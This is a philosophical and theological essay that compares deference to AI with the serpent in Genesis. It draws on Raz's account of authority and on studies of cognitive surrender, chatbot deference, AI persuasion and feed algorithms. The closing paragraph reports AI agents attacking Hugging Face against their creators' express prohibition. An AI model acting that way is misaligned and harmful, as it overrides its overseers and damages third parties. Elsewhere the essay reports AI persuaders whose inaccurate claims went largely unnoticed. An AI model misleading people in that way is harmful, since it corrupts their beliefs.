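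He also doesn't explain the image of God as an office of rule. He cites Genesis 1:26-27 and says that God created people for relationship with him, with one another and with creation. Their dignity is a gift that doesn't depend on what they can do, so a machine that outperforms them doesn't diminish it. This is close to the relational view of the image, and it changes what can be wrong with deferring to AI. If the image isn't an office of rule, people who let AI decide for them haven't abandoned that office, and the harm must lie in what the habit does to them and to others.

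Leo warns that the speed and ease of AI answers can encourage people to rely on them too much and can weaken their own judgment. Because the answers seem objective, people may overlook the assumptions of those who designed and trained the system. He wants schools to teach students when not to use AI, as well as how to use it.

In public life, Leo fears that institutions will leave decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputations entirely to automated systems, which cannot show mercy or hope that people can change. When an algorithm decides who is worthy and no one takes responsibility for the decision, the person it turns down has nobody to argue with. An applicant can at least tell a harsh loan officer that the missed payments date from a divorce. Leo calls for accountability, by which somebody identifiable should have to justify the decision, and people should be able to challenge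 it and have the damage put right.

He also writes about an "architecture of visibility", meaning that whoever controls what people see online can shape their opinions and choices without forbidding anything. This applies directly to recommendation systems. The serpent works in a similar way, directing the woman's attention without giving orders, but Leo does not make this comparison there.

Leo comes close to the inversion reading in two places, though through a different argument. He says that when technology becomes the standard for judging everything, it begins to determine what matters. Ansell similarly describes an idol as a created thing that has the final say. Leo also calls for people to "disarm" AI, which includes rejecting the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Defenders of the inversion reading likewise say that the serpent's cleverness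 gave it no authority over the couple. But Leo makes this remark while discussing companies and states that race for dominance, so he is referring at least partly to their claim to govern.

Leo's view of AI also raises a problem that Adam and Eve did not have. He says that AI systems have no conscience and don't judge good and evil, although they can imitate people who do. On the autonomy reading, Adam and Eve claimed a judgment that belonged to God. Someone who lets a chatbot settle a moral question gives that judgment up, and if Leo is right, the chatbot makes no judgment in its place.

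### The work of human hands

Writers who call reliance on AI idolatry often quote Psalm 115, which ridicules idols of silver and gold for having mouths that can't speak and eyes that can't see. The pastor Doug Wilson opens *AI-dolatry* with the passage. An article from The Gospel Coalition also applies the psalm to AI, which it calls the *imago hominis*, or image of man. On this view, humans are a broken image of God, and AI is a broken image of humans because it picks up their prejudices and deceptions from their writing. The psalm adds that those who make idols become like them. Gladd made the same kind of argument when he said that Adam and Eve grew to resemble the serpent.

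The psalm has an obvious weakness as a description of AI, because it mocks idols for being unable to speak, and chatbots can. The article answers that AI lacks the consciousness, moral agency and image of God that lie behind human speech. That may be so, but people took silent statues for gods, while AI gives its users detailed and often sensible answers. The serpent is the better comparison in this respect, because it spoke and the woman found it persuasive.

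The Gospel Coalition article also grants that AI's output may already surpass any single person's in some respects, but maintains that this doesn't make AI greater in nature. Anyone who ranks AI below humans now needs a similar distinction between ability and nature, because a ranking based on ability would have to be revised with every new model and would already put AI above humans on some tasks.

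It isn't always clear which created thing is supposed to be the idol. *AI and the Grammar of Descent*, in Christian Scholar's Review, says that people marvel at AI as the work of human hands, and so become less willing to trust in God and "more willing to trust in Man". Here the idol is humanity, and AI is evidence of its greatness. This fits the autonomy reading well but the inversion reading badly, since people who worship their own ingenuity have not put anything beneath them in charge.

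The New Testament scholar James McGrath raises a slightly different worry in *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), on his blog religionprof. He says he worries less about a conscious AI rebelling than about people regarding something they made as divine. Taken at face value, this makes the manufactured thing an idol that its makers look up to, which is closer to the inversion reading and closer still to the bronze snake that the Israelites ended up worshipping. A rebelling machine would take power from people who were trying to keep it, whereas in the case McGrath fears, people would exalt the machine even if it were entirely obedient.

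Even so, treating something as divine is different from doing what it suggests. A person can be in awe of AI as a human triumph without ever taking its advice, or can follow a navigation app to work every morning and watch whatever film a streaming service plays next without feeling any reverence.

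## When does following an AI's advice count as obeying it?

A commuter who follows a navigation app to work every day may be obeying it even if he doesn't revere it, depending on how he uses its directions. He is obeying it if he turns wherever the arrow points even when he can see a traffic jam ahead, but not if he compares the predicted times and chooses his own road.

### Four uses of an answer

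Suppose a man has been offered a job in another city. If he asks a chatbot what flats cost there and puts the figures into his budget, he is only using information. He is taking advice if he then asks what he should do, reads that the long hours would be hard on his children, and thinks about whether that is true and how much it matters.

Suppose a man with a job offer asks a chatbot whether the new firm's pension scheme is sound. He can't judge pension schemes himself, so he believes the answer. This is how people defer to experts, and it leaves the decision about the job to him. But if he resolves to do whatever the chatbot recommends, gets the reply "Take it", and resigns from his present job that afternoon, he has accepted a directive as settling what to do.

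Strictly speaking, only the resignation is obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who says that obeying someone means "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it". A man who takes the job because the chatbot's point about the salary convinced him has not obeyed it, even if its reply ended with an instruction. *Authority* also separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act, as a court summons does.

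By these standards, the woman in Eden deferred to the serpent about death and God's motives but did not obey it. The man who resigns because of a two-word reply goes further toward obedience than she did.

### Raz on authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential modern account of when obedience makes sense. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". People usually weigh a new consideration against the others they have. A legitimate directive replaces part of that weighing, because it is both a reason to do something and a reason not to act on some of the considerations against it. For example, if a manager tells an employee to do a task in a certain way, the employee should not refuse because another way would be quicker, but he may refuse because the manager's way is dangerous.

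Raz thought a person normally has authority over someone who would do better by following that person's directives than by working things out alone. "Better" means better by the reasons the follower already has, and the directives must also rest on those reasons. A diver, for example, wants to avoid the bends but can't feel the nitrogen in her blood, so she does best to come up at the rate her dive computer shows.

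Raz sees nothing servile in this. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes him comparing authority with advice and with "technical devices". In each case, Raz says, "one's ultimate self-reliance is preserved", because a person's own judgment leads him to rely on them. This seriously challenges the view that following AI must reverse the order of ruler and ruled.

Raz set conditions, however. One is that the matter must not be one where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could pick better friends for a man called Alf than he would, but the example suggests that he should still pick them himself. Raz also held that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", since otherwise they would improve their conduct only by luck. The man with the job offer seems to meet neither condition.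 He has no evidence that chatbots choose careers well, and a person may reasonably prefer to choose his own career even if he chooses badly.

Stephen Darwall objected that good results don't create authority. A client may do better with his money by following his financial adviser, but the adviser has no standing to demand it, and the client owes him no apology if he buys a boat instead. Raz answered that people can have a duty to follow directives even if nobody has a right to demand it. Darwall's example still seems to show that skill doesn't confer the right to direct. This helps the inversion reading, which depends on the serpent's cleverness giving it no authority over Adam and Eve.

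A chatbot may also be unable to issue directives. David Enoch holds that someone who issues a directive must intend to give the other person a reason to act, and must intend the other person to recognise that intention. Many religious writers believe that chatbots have no intentions. If they and Enoch are right, the man who resigns gives the reply whatever authority it has over him, treating it as a command although nobody issued one, as people sometimes do with horoscopes.

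### Balaam's donkey and the ant

Scripture approves of learning from lesser creatures. Proverbs 6:6 sends the sluggard to the ant, to "consider its ways and be wise". So the inversion reading, in which Adam and Eve went wrong by following a creature beneath them, doesn't have to rule out learning from an animal or a machine.

In Numbers 22, a diviner named Balaam is riding to meet a king who wants him to curse Israel. An angel blocks the road with a drawn sword, and the donkey sees it but Balaam doesn't. She turns off into a field, then crushes his foot against a wall, and finally lies down under him. He beats her each time. God lets her speak, and she asks what she has done to deserve the beatings and whether she has ever behaved this way before. Balaam admits that she hasn't. God then opens his eyes, and the angel tells him that he would be dead if the donkey had not turned aside.

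Ansell points out that Balaam's donkey is the only animal besides the serpent to speak in the first five books of the Bible, and that her role is positive. Like the serpent, she begins with a question. Her question about her record is also a good argument, because a donkey that has carried a man safely for years and suddenly won't go forward has probably noticed something.

The ant poses little difficulty for the inversion reading, because the sluggard obeys nobody when he watches an insect and draws a conclusion. Balaam's donkey is harder to reconcile with it, because she overrules her rider. Balaam has ordinary human authority over her and uses it three times, but the angel takes her side. A creature under human rule was therefore right to refuse a human's direction.

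A defender can reply that the donkey kept Balaam from opposing God, whereas the serpent led the couple to disobey him. That fits Ansell's rule that people must hear creation's voice in the light of God's. The reply works for Genesis, where the creature's word conflicted with God's. But a man who asks a chatbot about a pension scheme isn't usually setting aside anything God has told him. Writers who apply the reading to AI and leave out the conflict with God's word forbid too much, because by their rule Balaam would have been wrong to listen to his donkey.

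### A thousand scans

Machines can also be better than people at a given task. In an example with invented figures, a doctor must say whether each of 1,000 scans shows a tumour. Working alone, she makes 150 errors, while an AI system makes 80. The hospital then shows her the system's answers and lets her override them. She does so 100 times, correcting 30 errors and changing 70 right answers to wrong ones. The total is now 80 − 30 + 70 = 120 errors, which is 30 fewer than she made alone but 40 more than if she had accepted all the system's answers.

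The system errs on 8 per cent of scans, so 100 random overrides would have corrected about eight errors. She corrected 30, which means she wasn't guessing. But because each answer is yes or no, an override corrects an error when the system was wrong and adds one when it was right. Although she noticed errors far more often than chance, she would have to be right in more than half of her overrides to reduce the total.

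In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that if a system reliably outperforms its user, she should let its output replace her own reasons. The argument for this view is that adding her opinion to the output risks making the result worse. Lange objects that users may assume a successful system has already taken their evidence into account when it hasn't. A human expert facing a question beyond his competence may hesitate or contradict himself, but a system often shows no such signs. And if the system doesn't explain its output, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with that output has no reasons left.

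Lange would have users treat the output as a weighty reason alongside their own. They should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference if the question is outside the field where the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they know something the system plausibly didn't take into account. On a routine scan, his rule therefore has much the same result as the view he rejects. It also resembles Raz's advice to depart from a directive only in clear cases.

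Such a rule might have helped the doctor. Suppose she had overridden the system on only 20 scans, where the patient's notes mentioned an old operation that the system had no record of, and had been right about 15 of them. The total would have been 70 errors, fewer than either she or the system made alone. But she would have to know which cases were the exceptions. In the original example she doesn't, so deferring to the system is more accurate. Experiments would have to show whether real doctors do better, since nothing in Genesis guarantees it. Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for this kind of trust, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

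### Looking for the wrong elsewhere

A defender who accepts the arithmetic can't say the doctor does wrong simply by deferring. Any fault must lie in who sets the goals, who may question the answer, or who is responsible for the result.

There are independent reasons to think that good results don't settle who should be in charge. The philosopher Thomas Christiano adapts a story about George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. George best acts on his own reasons by following their orders, so on Raz's account the Nazis seem to have authority over him. That is hard to believe, and a sensible person would say instead that he is using them.

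In the hospital, whether the doctor does better than the system depends on how much worse we judge a missed tumour to be than a false alarm. Suppose the system's 80 errors were 60 missed tumours and 20 false alarms. Suppose the doctor's 30 corrections were all missed tumours, and the 70 correct answers she changed all became false alarms. Her 120 errors are then 30 missed tumours and 90 false alarms. She has halved the number of patients sent home with an undetected tumour, but frightened 70 more healthy people. If a missed tumour is more than about two and a third times as bad as a false alarm, she has done better than the system despite making more errors.

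Engineers could adjust the system to make the same trade, so this doesn't show that the hospital needs her to read the scans. Somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one tumour, and counting errors can't settle that. The system serves ends that people have set if the hospital makes this decision with its patients in mind. But staff who keep the software's default balance have left part of their job to its manufacturer, perhaps without noticing.

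People can also lose the ability to question an answer without anyone taking it from them. Lange warns that specialists who always defer may lose the skill they would need to catch a mistake. After ten years of agreeing with the system, the doctor may still be able to override it but not know when she should. The hospital could guard against this by having her read some scans unaided, even though she would be less accurate on those.

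According to the encyclopedia, Nathan Adams adds to Raz's account that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. A program that classifies scans can't recognise a responsibility, so a person must be responsible for the result. That person should not be the doctor if the hospital forbids her to disagree with the program, because she would be taking the blame for a decision she had no power to make.

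### Office and skill

Defenders of the inversion reading have a religious reason to care about these questions. If dominion is an office, people don't lose it when something else outperforms them, since, as DeBenedictis says of Psalm 8, they did nothing to earn it. A ship's captain may follow all of a harbour pilot's advice about the rocks and still be the captain, because he chose the port, can ask why they are turning, and must answer to the owners if the ship sinks. The doctor can rely on the system in the same way.

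So the idea of an office supports the defender's reply, because it explains why a system that reads scans better than any doctor has no claim to decide what the hospital is for. But it can also support deference. A deputy governs for the benefit of the king and his subjects. If a doctor is a deputy in this sense, and 40 more patients in every thousand get wrong answers when she relies on her own judgment, her office may require her to defer to the system, provided the errors are equally serious.

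The idea of an office also doesn't show which decisions belong to it, and Genesis 1:28 doesn't mention medical or career decisions. Raz's condition about deciding for oneself is more useful because it depends on whether making a good decision matters more than who makes it. Patients mainly want their scans read correctly, whoever reads them, but most people would not want a better-qualified stranger to choose their spouse. A defender can adopt this condition and add that God wants people to make certain choices themselves. But he then needs an argument for each kind of choice that doesn't rest on the word "dominion" alone.

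Treating formal authority as enough to keep the office also risks making the office impossible to betray. The man who resigned because of a chatbot's two-word reply chose to consult it, could have questioned it, and will live with the consequences, so he has formally been in charge throughout. To say that he still gave something up, a defender has to hold that the power to question counts only if a person is able and sometimes willing to use it. By that standard, a captain who would rather run onto the rocks than question his pilot has kept little of his office, even though he is still formally in command.

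### A feed that gives no orders

A social media feed may offer no answer to follow or question. Suppose the accounts a woman follows have published 500 new posts, and her app shows her 20. It doesn't tell her to read any of them. She skips some, enjoys others and disagrees with a few, but the software has already selected the 4 per cent of posts she can choose from.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the political philosopher Seth Lazar describes platforms that "determine what we see and engage with online", and contrasts them with channels that only carry messages. He had earlier observed, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), that computer systems "shape the options among which we choose".

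On Raz's account, the woman hasn't obeyed anything, because no directive has replaced her own weighing of reasons. But the feed affects the evidence she weighs. Suppose 50 of the 500 posts complain about a planned bypass, but 10 of the 20 she sees do. She sensibly concludes that the town is in uproar. An order to believe this would probably have been less effective, because she could have refused it.

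The serpent's opening question is a closer parallel to an AI's advice than an order would be. It turns the conversation to the one forbidden tree, although the couple may eat from all the others, and the woman then looks and reasons for herself with her attention already on that tree.

The feed has more control than the serpent in some respects. The serpent hid none of the other trees from Eve, whereas the feed kept 480 posts off the app user's screen. Eve also heard the serpent's question and corrected it, but the user can't correct a selection of posts in that way because it contains no statement for her to deny.

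On the inversion reading, the couple's offence was to act on the serpent's assurance that they would not die. The only assurances in a social media feed are in the posts, which other people wrote. Using a feed therefore resembles only the start of the conversation in Eden, before anyone has eaten. Kline would count even that as a failure, but most readers would say the woman had not yet done anything wrong.

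Selecting posts isn't wrong in itself, either. Few people want to read 500 posts, and an app that showed only the newest 20 would leave out just as many. Again, it matters who sets the goal. If the woman has asked to see her family's posts first, the software is carrying out her instructions, and she is clearly in charge. But if the company has ranked the posts to keep her scrolling, she may spend the evening serving its purpose while believing she is pleasing herself.

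In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar objects that a few employees at private companies design these algorithms, and that they have no suitable authority to shape people's shared life so extensively. He also argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that a person's relations with a bot have so far amounted to relations with other people, such as those who run the company or designed the bot. If he is right, a woman who lets her feed direct her attention is being directed by engineers and their managers, whom the created order places neither above nor below her.

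## Do people defer to AI in the way the argument assumes?

The man who resigned because a chatbot told him to is an invented example. Writers who warn against taking direction from AI assume that real people behave somewhat as he did, accepting answers without weighing them, on matters that are theirs to decide. Recent research covers parts of this behaviour, but seldom all of it.

Earlier research had mixed results. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because of a false fire warning even though the other instruments look normal. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion. People who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it for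 a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, in which ordinary people gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. These findings can all be true, since people may trust a machine until they see it make a mistake.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

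In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven questions at a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Those who worked alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 per cent on average against 65 for those who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

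Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over a task but keeps control of the reasoning.

The figure of 79.8 per cent can mislead because it covers only the questions on which people opened the chatbot. They followed its wrong answer on about 42 per cent of all the questions on which it would have given one. Many of them would also have made the same mistake unaided, since the people working alone got more than half the questions wrong. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the damage. It amounts to about 14 extra wrong answers per hundred questions, which is still a lot for adults who could have checked the sums themselves.

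The experiment also can't fully separate deferring to the chatbot from being convinced by it. Someone who copied its answer without reading the explanation and someone who studied the explanation and found it persuasive both count as following it, but only the first deferred in the strict sense. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which looks like deference. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, but that may only mean they recognized a bad explanation.

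Haste doesn't seem to be the cause. In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question. These participants followed wrong answers about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3 against 74.6 per cent). In a third, with 450 people, the researchers paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each question how they had done. This weakened the effect but did not remove it. If people had followed the chatbot only because they expected it to be right, learning that it was often wrong should have made them warier. The persistence of the effect is therefore some of the best evidence for surrender, although seven questions give people little time to learn.

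Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where both researchers work, says the findings carry "significant implications for anyone managing people". They may, but the findings come from puzzles, so applying them to management is a large step, and applying them to dominion is a larger one. A puzzle has one right answer, whoever solves it, so someone who accepts an AI's wrong answer about the price of a ball has not let it make a personal decision, such as which career to choose.

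### Calling the machine master

Chat logs come closer to such decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models rate each conversation and summarise the patterns instead of reading the conversations themselves. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the main model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

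One of the four risk factors the researchers tracked was "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as an authority over himself. At the severe level, users treat it as sovereign or divine, with statements such as "I submit to your wisdom completely". According to Anthropic, this occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, which would be fewer than 400 in the whole sample. It was the rarest of the four. The mild level, where a user tells Claude that it is the expert on some subject, occurred in about 1 in 175.

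Even the severe figure probably includes some conversations it shouldn't. Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 539 conversations that the models had rated moderate or severe. Most commonly, users treated Claude as a mentor or expert adviser. In the next most common pattern, users placed themselves above Claude and required it to call them "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Some other conversations were role-play. Users addressed Claude as a goddess or "Lord" in some of the less common cases.

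People handed over decisions much more often than they declared submission. The researchers also rated how far users let Claude decide value-laden actions, such as what to write to a partner or whether to leave one. In about 1 in 113 conversations, according to Anthropic's chart, this reached the moderate level, where a user regularly delegates significant decisions and keeps asking what to do. About 1 in 6,000 reached the severe level, where someone outsources many decisions across different parts of life. Users regularly relied on Claude to tell right from wrong in about 1 in 210 conversations, and systematically did so in about 1 in 2,100.

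These rates would be higher if people used Claude only for personal matters, since about 40 per cent of the conversations concerned software. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. So a warning to people who ask AI to run their romantic relationships applies to more of these conversations than a warning to people who revere it, which applies to very few.

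The users mostly initiated this by asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and they usually accepted the reply with little resistance. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along. This supports the religious writers on one point, because Adam and Eve also give up their position without being forced in the inversion reading. Some users later regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs of such harmful actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, though they would have missed users who did not return to complain.

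Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only when it leads to a false belief, a value judgment that isn't really the user's own, or an action that conflicts with the user's values. A child's deference to a parent or a patient's to a doctor need not be harmful. By this standard, a woman who lets Claude write every message to her boyfriend is no worse off if the messages say what she would want to say. Someone who holds the inversion reading might still object, because their concern is who directs whom. Both sides could accept all the figures, so the data can't settle the disagreement.

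The study also covers only one company's chatbot, two of its four authors are affiliated with that company, and the ratings come from the company's own models. It counts conversations rather than people, and can't show what users did over several months. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether people had become more deferential or different people were leaving ratings.

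### Persuasion

AI can also change people's minds by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

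The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI's lead was larger over professional canvassers (5.9 points) and ordinary members of the public (8.2 points). In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

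Being persuaded differs from deferring, because someone who changes her mind over an argument has weighed a reason and may reject the next one. A person persuaded by an AI has no more submitted to it than a donor has submitted to the canvasser who persuaded her to give.

The researchers' explanation of the AI's advantage suggests that its arguments mattered. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable factual claims in its conversations also fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims persuaded people more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews other experiments in which AI systems changed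 people's views mainly by supplying facts and evidence. If people had simply deferred to the AI, the amount of information it gave them should have mattered less.

But people can hardly check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People whose AI partner made more false claims were barely more likely to suspect it of making things up. They may have weighed the argument but taken its facts on trust. Suppose an AI tells a man that a bypass like the one planned for his town cut accidents by 40 per cent elsewhere. He thinks about it and decides the accidents matter more than the lost fields. He has made the decision himself but deferred to the AI on the 40 per cent figure. The woman in Eden did something similar when she took the serpent's word about death and then judged the fruit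 for herself.

Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the policy experiments rated their views again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation with an AI evidently doesn't give it much lasting influence over most people, though many conversations might.

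### What happens when the feed changes

Researchers test a social media feed's influence by changing what it shows, since a feed doesn't give answers or argue a case of its own. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users in the summer of 2023 either to the feed X's algorithm selects or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 of them completed a final survey.

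The results depended on which feed people had been using before. Among those on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions in a conservative direction. About 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small.

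Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. An earlier experiment had a similar result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. On X, switching the algorithm on or off didn't affect which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other (affective polarization).

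Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the one-way effect. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began following those accounts. They would keep seeing the posts after the algorithm was turned off, because they now followed the accounts themselves. However, the people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

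Other researchers have re-ranked feeds themselves. One experiment on X, which Gauthier and colleagues mention, used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down and did affect polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a similar method on Facebook, X and Reddit in 2024, comparing five ways of altering feeds with an unaltered one. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. These experiments can show what a different ranking would do, but they are less informative about the rankings companies use. The people who keep the extension may also be more patient with research than most users.

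The positive results show that what people see can affect what they think, but not that people take direction from a feed. On X, the change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, even though the algorithm showed them more conservative posts too. The feed's influence therefore seems limited mainly to people already inclined to agree with what it showed them.

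### Spiritual advice

In November 2025 Barna Group, an American research firm that studies religion, asked 1,514 US adults whether they agreed that spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor". Christianity Daily reports that 30 per cent agreed strongly or somewhat, as did 34 per cent of practicing Christians and about 40 per cent of Generation Z and millennials.

Barna carried out the research with Gloo, a listed company that sells technology to churches and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The title of Gloo's announcement, *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans’ Lives, New Research Reveals* (2026), claims more than the question can support. Someone who distrusts pastors and chatbots equally could agree that their advice is equally trustworthy. People could also agree without ever having asked an AI for spiritual advice, let alone followed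 it.

In May 2026, Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reported that 48 per cent of practicing Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, and 62 per cent would trust it about money. 960 The Patriot's *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds* explains that the 48 per cent includes both people who would trust its advice "completely" and those who would trust it "somewhat". Yet 83 per cent worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 72 per cent that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. These answers are easier to reconcile if "somewhat" means that people would listen to the advice and then check it.

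Some Christians already act on this trust. Roughly 40 per cent of practicing Christians told Barna that AI had helped them study the Bible, pray or grow spiritually. But a concordance can also help people study the Bible without their deferring to it. And the November question compared AI with a pastor, who is also a creature. A Christian who ranks a chatbot's advice with her pastor's may be overrating the chatbot or underrating the pastor, but she hasn't said that she trusts either of them as she trusts God.

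### Allegiance

The laboratory experiments measure whether people accept an answer, the debates measure whether they change their opinion, and the feed experiments measure the effects of what they see. None of these studies measures idolatry in Ansell's sense, which concerns whose word a person treats as final. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball problem will probably drop it as soon as a friend works it out on paper. The closest evidence comes from the Claude conversations, where the severe ratings cover users who say things like "I only trust your ethical guidance", but the transcripts don't show whether those users go on to follow the guidance.

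To test allegiance, researchers would need a conflict between the AI and something a person regards as God's command. Suppose a woman believes that God forbids her to work on Sundays, and a chatbot advises her to accept a Sunday shift. If she accepts it, the researchers can record her choice but not her reason. She may have put the chatbot's word above God's, or she may have needed the money. Or the chatbot may have convinced her that she had misunderstood the commandment, in which case she would still be trying to obey God, like the prophet in 1 Kings 13 who ate a forbidden meal because another prophet said an angel had brought new instructions.

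## Where does the comparison between the serpent and AI fail?

A woman who takes a Sunday shift on a chatbot's advice may be disobeying what she believes God commanded, as Adam and Eve did. But on the inversion reading, at least, the serpent was an animal God made, while the chatbot is a commercial product.

### Something people made

The serpent in Genesis is one of the creatures God made, whereas AI is made by people. Biblical writers often discuss things that people make and then trust, and they call them idols. Latham, in *The Tool-Servant Doctrine*, opens a newsletter essay on AI with Psalm 115. The idols in that psalm can't speak, which makes them a poor match for chatbots, but other passages describe people asking idols for advice. The prophet Hosea says that Israel consults a wooden idol and takes answers from a diviner's rod (4:12). In Ezekiel 21:21 the king of Babylon stops at a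 fork in the road and consults his idols about which way to march, much as a driver consults a navigation app.

A defender of the comparison can answer that the human origin of AI strengthens the charge. If people shouldn't take direction from an animal that God put under them, they have even less excuse for taking it from an object they made. This seems right about whoever built the object. But most people who use a chatbot didn't help make it, so a maker's authority over his product doesn't explain why they should rank above it. Dominion does, because God gives it to the whole human race in Genesis 1:28. The inversion reading therefore supplies an explanation that the passages about idols lack.

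The serpent also resembles AI more than the idols do in competence. Habakkuk says a piece of wood cannot give guidance because there is no breath in it (2:19), and the king in Ezekiel who consulted idols could have done as well by chance. But a driver who ignores her navigation app will often arrive late. The serpent was right about some things too, since the couple's eyes did open. Still, the idols are probably the better choice for a preacher who wants a single text about trusting AI, because he won't have to persuade anyone that the serpent was an ordinary animal.

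### No will to tempt anyone

Tempting someone means trying to get him to do wrong, which requires a will. DeBenedictis thinks AI has no will and only carries out the goals of the people who design and deploy it. If he is right, a chatbot cannot tempt its user, even if its output leads him to do wrong.

The passenger still misses his train, even if no one meant to deceive him, and he is partly to blame if he had good reason to doubt the timetable. The inversion reading likewise concerns what Adam and Eve did with the serpent's word. None of its steps depends on the serpent's motives, so Ansell can hold that the serpent bore the couple no malice and still blame them for how they listened to it.

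But although Ansell's serpent has no malice, it is wise, means what it says, and has noticed something about the tree. Like an honest adviser who turns out to be wrong, it has beliefs, whereas DeBenedictis thinks a chatbot has no understanding of what it produces. Ansell has to use the bronze snake as his example of people going astray over something with no mind, and that leads back to idols. Most Christians disagree with him and consider the serpent malicious, so they have even less reason to liken it to a mindless program.

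DeBenedictis may be too confident that AI systems only carry out human goals. *My, Boží AI aneb Unikla umělá inteligence ze zahrady Eden* ("We, God's AI, or Has Artificial Intelligence Escaped from the Garden of Eden"), an essay in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, discusses AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. According to the essay, no human ordered the attack, and the AI's creators had expressly forbidden it. That doesn't prove that the agents had a will in any sense a theologian would recognise, since a river can flood against everyone's wishes without having a will. But a program that breaks into a company's computers behaves much more like something with a goal than a river does.

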